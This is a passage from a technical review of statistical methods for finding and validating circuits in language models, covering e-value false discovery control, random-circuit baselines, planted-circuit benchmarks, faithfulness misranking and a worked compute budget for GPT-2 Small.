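With 144 heads and a target false discovery rate of α = 5%, a head selected alone needs an e-value of at least 2,880. If ten heads are selected together, each needs only 288. Capital that grows by 3.5% per prompt reaches 2,880 after 232 prompts and 288 after 165. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof that the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of heads with no effect, however the e-values depend on one another.

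E-values also suit evidence that arrives in stages. If a head has an e-value of 3 on one set of prompts and 10 on a new set, the researcher can multiply them to get 30, even if they ran the second test because of the first result. Two *p*-values are harder to combine when one test led to the other. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) extends e-BH to evidence that accumulates over time.

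The drawback is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so the procedure misses real effects. Converting *p*-values to e-values makes this worse. One of Wang and Ramdas's conversions, *p*<sup>−1/2</sup> − 1, turns a head's *p*-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 99. Benjamini–Hochberg would select that head even if no other head had a small *p*-value, but e-BH would select it only if at least 30 heads had e-values that large. Building e-values directly from the bets is better.

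Asiaee plans to add e-BH to CIF and suggests using the intervals during a search to drop weak candidates early. This proposed search would be the kind of bandit method that circuit discovery still lacks.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

An interval for a circuit's score doesn't show how well a random circuit would have done. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared a candidate circuit with 100 random ones, each built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They counted how many of these the candidate beat on faithfulness, then used a binomial test to decide whether it would beat at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% level, a candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

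Larger random circuits are harder to beat. The published circuits for indirect object identification and the date-range task beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Two circuits from smaller models, the induction circuit (for repeated sequences) and one for Python documentation, beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Shi and colleagues also tested necessity by removing each circuit and comparing the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. All four circuits did more damage than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The Python circuit failed the test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including that circuit itself. For indirect object identification and date ranges, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when the ablation used values from corrupted prompts, but not when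 it used zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score is unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge changes the output more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

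| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequences | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Date ranges | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the date-range circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show that it departs from the ideal, so a poor circuit could pass if there are few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

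### Choosing a harder comparison

Random circuits are often a very weak baseline. Makou and colleagues found that random circuits of the same size scored between 0 and 0.004 on subject–verb agreement. To test whether circuits are specific to their task, they also tried the circuits they had found for copying repeated words. Those scored at most 0.022 in three of the models, but up to 0.173 in the smallest. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports gaps of 86 to 94 percentage points between its circuits and random edges in four models. It also reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between the circuits found when the search was repeated on three sets of prompts.

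Random subsets do much better in a small model with a lot of redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a 16-head transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Its six-head circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and random sets of six heads averaged 0.869. Of 200 random sets, eight did at least as well as the circuit. Under Shi and colleagues' method, this supports the claim that the circuit beats 90% of random sets, but not that it beats 95%. There are only 8,008 possible sets of six heads, so one could test them all and find the circuit's exact rank.

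These comparisons all need held-out prompts, because the search selected the candidate, but not the random circuits, for a high score on the search prompts.

The score used for the comparison can also favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each search method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, then compared pairs of same-sized circuits from the same method. In one group of circuits found with EAP-IG, faithfulness favoured the circuit with worse held-out behaviour in 24.4% of pairs when activations were replaced with values from other prompts, and in 46.2% with mean replacement, close to the 50% expected by chance. More prompts would narrow the intervals around those faithfulness scores, but the scores would still measure the same behaviour.

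*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing practice to its own comparison with randomised networks. It also suggests less drastic alterations, such as resetting only some layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training. For an adaptive search, a fair test repeats the whole search on each altered network and compares the best circuits on held-out prompts, so that every network has the same chance of producing a lucky result. With randomised weights, reaching the 5% level this way takes at least 19 altered networks, which would add about 745,000 passes to the earlier search of 39,200.

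## Checking a search procedure against known answers

An unreliable search can, by luck, find a circuit that passes every test in the last section. To judge the search, a researcher runs it many times on problems with known answers and records how much of each answer it finds and how many forward passes it takes. The known answers come from testing every component, from models built to contain a particular circuit, or from published circuits.

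### Testing every component

Sovrano and colleagues checked group search against brute force. For searches that test one head at a time, such as successive halving, a researcher can test each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads once on every prompt and store the results. The researcher can then simulate a thousand searches with different prompt orders by looking up those results, without running the model again. Group tests and greedy searches change several heads together, so they still require running the model.

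For neurons, sweeping one whole layer is better than sweeping a random sample across layers. If 37 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons matter, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them, which is too few to measure recall (the share of important components that a search finds).

The reference sweep has errors too. A head whose true effect equals the threshold lands above it in about half of all sweeps, so even a perfect search would be marked wrong on that head half the time. Comparing two sweeps on separate prompts shows how closely they agree, and no search can be expected to match the reference much more closely than that. A sweep that tests heads one at a time also gives both heads in an OR gate an effect of zero, so a search that correctly finds the pair is marked wrong twice.

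### Planted circuits

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a program into transformer weights. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, contains small "semi-synthetic" transformers with specified circuits. In both cases the researcher knows which components carry out the computation, including any that matter only in combination.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification and measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it. A random ranking would score 0.5. The best gradient method scored 0.81, plain edge attribution patching 0.73, and exact patching of each edge 0.28. Exact patching had come closest to the ideal on GPT-2 Small, so its success there was a poor guide to its reliability.

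The size of a planted circuit depends on whether it is defined by components or by edges. InterpBench specifies components, while most searches return edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that keeping only the 30 edges listed for one planted circuit could lose part of its computation. Reproducing the original behaviour exactly meant keeping every outgoing edge of every listed component, 587 edges in total. A search that returned exactly the 30 listed edges would have a recall of 100% measured against those edges, but 5% measured against the 587.

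Planted tasks can also be too easy. On ten of them, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers on at least 99.7% of unseen prompts on average, so a better method could not show an improvement. These tasks can still expose a bad method, as on one of the ten, where plain EAP averaged 26%.

### Published circuits

Circuits found by people come from models that nobody designed, but the circuits may be incomplete or wrong. The published circuit for Python documentation gives the same answer as its model on only 34% of unseen prompts. Three of the four automated methods in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found circuits of the same size that matched the model slightly more often on average, on between 34.5% and 37.2% of prompts. Scoring those methods by how many of the published edges they recovered would penalise them for improving on the published circuit.

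Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how far recall and faithfulness can diverge. Their software library, CircuitKIT, runs several search methods through one interface. They compared each method's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from the published indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small:

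| Method | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Published heads found | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit, which trains a mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T, which tracks contributions forward | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T's 15-component circuit included none of the published heads, whereas 15 components drawn at random from the 144 heads and 12 MLPs would include 1.4 of them on average. Yet the circuit scored well on both kinds of faithfulness. Twelve of its components were MLPs, which the published circuit could not include because Wang and colleagues left MLPs intact when they tested it. The lack of overlap may therefore reflect the limits of the published circuit more than a failure of CD-T.

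Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to the way they converted its output, rather than to its search. ACDC normally returns a set of edges whose size depends on its threshold, and they had to convert that set into a fixed number of components.

### What MIB measures

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, mostly avoids needing a known circuit by scoring how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It tests GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the tasks each can do, and also includes the model with the planted circuit.

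For a circuit *C* in a network *N*, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Each method supplies circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. If *C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit with a share *k* of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

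CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well, including those that outperform the full model. CMD, ideally 0, increases when a circuit's performance differs from the full model's in either direction, so a method that leaves out the negative heads can improve its CPR but worsen its CMD. The range from 20% to 100% of the edges makes up four-fifths of each integral but is based on only three measurements, one of which is the full model.

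To compare heads with edges, MIB counts a component as all its outgoing edges, and each of its 768 output numbers as 1/768 of those edges. Methods that select whole components therefore use up their allowed number of edges quickly.

MIB separates its data more strictly than most circuit studies do. Researchers run the search on a training set, tune settings on a validation set, and can test the result on a public test set, while the leaderboard uses a private one. For indirect object identification, the four sets share no sentence templates, names, places or objects, so a circuit that fits only one template should score worse on the private set. But the multiple-choice task has only 50 private questions, so small differences between methods there may be due to chance.

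None of the scores includes compute. A leaderboard entry consists of edge scores or finished circuits, so a method is scored the same way whether it took a thousand passes or a billion. Compute affects the results only indirectly, because methods that were too slow to run have blank cells and exact patching had to use a smaller sample of prompts. EAP-IG with blended activations repeats its runs for every layer, so in GPT-2 Small it needs about 12 times as much compute as the version with blended inputs. The two versions almost tie on both scores for indirect object identification in that model, so a measure that included compute would clearly favour blending inputs.

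### Plotting recall against forward passes

The remedy is to plot what a search has found against the passes it has used so far. Suppose ten of the 720 head-and-position sites in GPT-2 Small matter, an exact test on 200 prompts always recognises one, and a site counts as found only after its exact test. Compare three procedures:

- *Random order* tests sites exactly, one after another.
- *Screening* spends 800 passes on gradient estimates, then tests sites in order of estimated effect. The ten important sites rank 1 to 6, 8, 12, 30 and 400.
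- *Heads first* sweeps the whole heads, then splits them by position, strongest first. The ten sites belong to ten different heads. Eight of these are among the ten strongest, and the other two rank 25th and 40th.

| Patched passes, including screening | Random order | Screening | Heads first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 3% | 80% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 90% | 0% |
| 40,000 | 28% | 90% | 80% |
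| 70,000 | 49% | 90% | 100% |
| 144,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The heads-first search would look useless at 20,000 passes but best at 70,000. These numbers are invented, but curves will often cross like this, because some procedures use many passes up front and others get stuck on a few badly ranked components. Sovrano and colleagues' 66% recall with 2% of the ablations is one point on such a curve. Each point should be an average over repeated searches on different prompts, shown with its spread.

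The length of the list affects recall as much as the budget does. In a model with 144 heads, a random list of 72 contains half of the important heads on average, while a random list of 26 contains 18%. Comparing recall therefore requires a fixed list length or a second curve for precision, the share of the list that is correct.

Faithfulness should also be measured at each budget. The researcher freezes the search's best circuit of a given size and scores it on held-out prompts. The passes used for scoring don't count towards the search budget, and their results must never influence the search. Fixing the circuit size is essential for ACDC, which starts with the full network and would otherwise score as perfectly faithful before it had tested anything.

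### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Plotting faithfulness makes sense only if better circuits get higher scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* first tested this without running a search. It made altered copies of four published circuits (three in GPT-2 Small) and ten planted ones by replacing some components with others chosen at random. The replacements ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, with 30 copies for most levels. Every copy was the same size as the original, so no circuit could score higher just by being larger.

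Each circuit then got two scores. The validation score was its faithfulness on 100 prompts, meaning how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. The test score was the share of its answers on 100 unseen prompts that matched the full model's or, for date ranges, the share that were valid. In the study, a pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the better test score has the lower faithfulness.

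The test always replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts. The validation score used either the same replacement, means or zeros. Adding up the counts for pairs of altered copies of the four published circuits gives:

| Replacement in the validation score | Misranked pairs | Misranked by at least 5 percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values from other prompts | 5.7% | 0.7% |
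| Means | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Zeros | 32.1% | 21.0% |

In the indirect object circuit, for example, swapping 48 of the 963 edges lowered agreement with the model from 99.0% to 94.7% on average. The altered copy still scored better than the original on faithfulness in 25 of 30 comparisons with mean replacement, but in only two with replacement values from other prompts.

The first row of the table is reassuring, since few of those mistakes had a large effect. Some are probably noise between circuits of nearly equal quality. The rows for means and zeros are harder to interpret, because the test used values from other prompts. They partly measure disagreement between kinds of replacement, and a test that used means might have favoured mean replacement.

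The study then compared circuits found in real searches by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which trains a mask over the edges). It limited each run to 30 minutes and cut each result to the size of the reference circuit. On the four tasks with published circuits, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs when ablation used values from other prompts, 27.6% when it used means and 41.2% when it used zeros. With values from other prompts, the average loss was under two percentage points for every method, because one method's circuits for a task tend to perform similarly. Changing the metric didn't solve the problem, since KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

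The proposed cause is *context distortion*. Components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and replacing that input changes what they compute. One circuit may score higher only because the replacement values disrupt it less. The study tested this on 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts, which makes noise an unlikely explanation for the errors. It restored the intact model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether this corrected the ranking. In 96 pairs, at least one of up to 50 attempts worked on both the validation prompts and the unseen ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. With up to 50 attempts, the ranking of a close pair could flip by chance, but the check on unseen prompts makes that explanation less likely.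 The restored values may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so the study offers this method as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

Any search that maximises faithfulness has this problem. It keeps the highest scorer of many circuits, so it favours circuits that happen to suit the replacement values, and a larger budget gives it more of these to choose from. Scoring the circuits the same way on new prompts doesn't help, as the 100 persistent pairs show. A safer procedure uses faithfulness to find several finalists of equal size, then picks the one that most often gives the model's answers on separate prompts. This still shows only that the circuit behaves like the model, since different mechanisms can give the same answers.

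### Stability and matched baselines

CircuitKIT automates two further checks that need no known answer. To check stability, it repeats the search on new samples of prompts and reports the rank correlation between the circuits' scores and how much the circuits overlap, using the same overlap measure as Méloux and colleagues. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six models and two tasks, with three samples each, and found average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92.

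Those values are less impressive than they look, because the circuits were large. In Llama-3.2-1B, they kept 371 of 528 components, or 70%. Two random sets that each keep a share *p* of the components have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is 0.54 for *p* = 0.7 and 0.05 for *p* = 0.1. An overlap of 0.80 should be compared with 0.54, not with zero. Stability is also no evidence of correctness, since a procedure that always returned the heads with the largest weights would be perfectly stable.

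CircuitKIT uses two baselines: random circuits of the same size, and circuits made of the components with the largest weights. On indirect object identification, the circuit scored 2.1 times as high as random ones in GPT-2 Small but only 1.2 times as high in Gemma-2-2B, although its patching faithfulness was 1.00 in both models.

Comparing a circuit with a random selection of the same size can change the conclusion of a fine-tuning experiment. Seth and colleagues retrained only the 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that a circuit search had marked as important for a set of yes/no questions. With one search method, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7%. Retraining a random 30% gave 66.7%, so the gain alone is weak evidence for the circuit. Over 16 combinations of model and selection method, the average difference between selected and random parts was −0.1 percentage points.

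### A worked budget for GPT-2 Small

The following plan is hypothetical. Its goal is to find a circuit of 20 head-and-position sites for indirect object identification among 720 candidates, using at most 50,000 passes for screening and search.

| Stage | New prompt pairs | Tests | Passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screening: gradient estimates for all 720 sites | 200 (set A) | 1 | 800 |
| Search: clean and corrupted runs | 200 (set B) | – | 400 |
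| Search: exact tests of the top 90 sites | – | 90 | 18,000 |
| Search: exact tests of 30 random rejected sites | – | 30 | 6,000 |
| Search: greedy deletion from the best 40 sites, in three orders | – | 120 | 24,000 |
| **Screening and search** | **400** | **241** | **49,200** |
| Choice among three finalists, with clean and corrupted runs | 200 (set C) | 3 | 1,000 |
| Held-out confirmation, with clean and corrupted runs | 877 (set D) | 2 | 3,508 |
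| Random controls: 100 circuits on 200 pairs from set D | – | 100 | 20,000 |
| **One complete search with checks** | **1,477** | **346** | **73,708** |
| Stability: repeat screening and search twice | 800 | 482 | 98,400 |
| **Total** | **2,277** | **828** | **172,108** |

The researcher uses the 30 rejected sites to check the screen. If none of them matters, the researcher can be 95% confident that the screen dropped fewer than about 60 important sites, which is a weak guarantee. Each greedy deletion stops when 20 sites remain. If a deletion would otherwise end with more than 20, it also drops the sites whose removal did the least damage, so all three finalists have the same size. The researcher picks the finalist that most often reproduces the model's answer on set C.

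Confirmation tests whether the frozen circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the researcher ablates the circuit in the intact model. If both scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, 877 pairs are enough to estimate them with 95% confidence that both estimates are within 0.05 of the true values. This holds only if the researcher checks the scores once, at the end. Checking along the way requires a confidence sequence. The random controls are sets of 20 drawn from the 90 shortlisted sites. Sets drawn from all 720 sites would be too easy to beat, and beating them wouldn't show whether the greedy stage added anything to the screening.

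Screening and search account for 29% of the plan's passes, and the repeats for more than half. The full plan takes more passes than an exact sweep of all 720 sites, though without the repeats it would take about half as many as the sweep. A researcher who has enough compute for the full plan should therefore consider the sweep instead. This would remove the risk of a bad screen, but the later stages would still be needed.

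An auditor needs a log with one row for every test, in the order the tests ran. These are sample rows, with invented results:

| Test | Rule that chose it | Sites | Prompts | Result | Decision |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest gradient estimate | 9.9 at "to" | B | recovery 0.31 | keep for greedy stage |
| 92 | Random draw from the 630 rejected sites, seed 7 | 4.7 at "gave" | B | recovery 0.00 | none |
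| 122 | First in deletion order 1 | 8.1 at "to" | B | faithfulness falls by 0.004 | delete |
| 242 | Finalist from order 1 | 20 sites | C | 93% agreement | compare with 243 and 244 |
| 245 | Best agreement in tests 242 to 244 | 20 sites | D | recovery 0.88 | report |

The full log also records the replacement values, the output measure, the standard error, the exact prompts and the code version. It includes crashed runs, abandoned settings and thresholds that the researcher tried and changed, because each was a chance to pick a lucky result. The auditor can use the log to recount the passes, confirm that no prompt from set D appears before test 245, and check that each rule, applied to the earlier rows, selects the next test. When a language-model agent chose the tests, replaying the rule may not produce the same choice, so the log must also include the agent's instructions, its stated hypothesis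 and its full output at each step.
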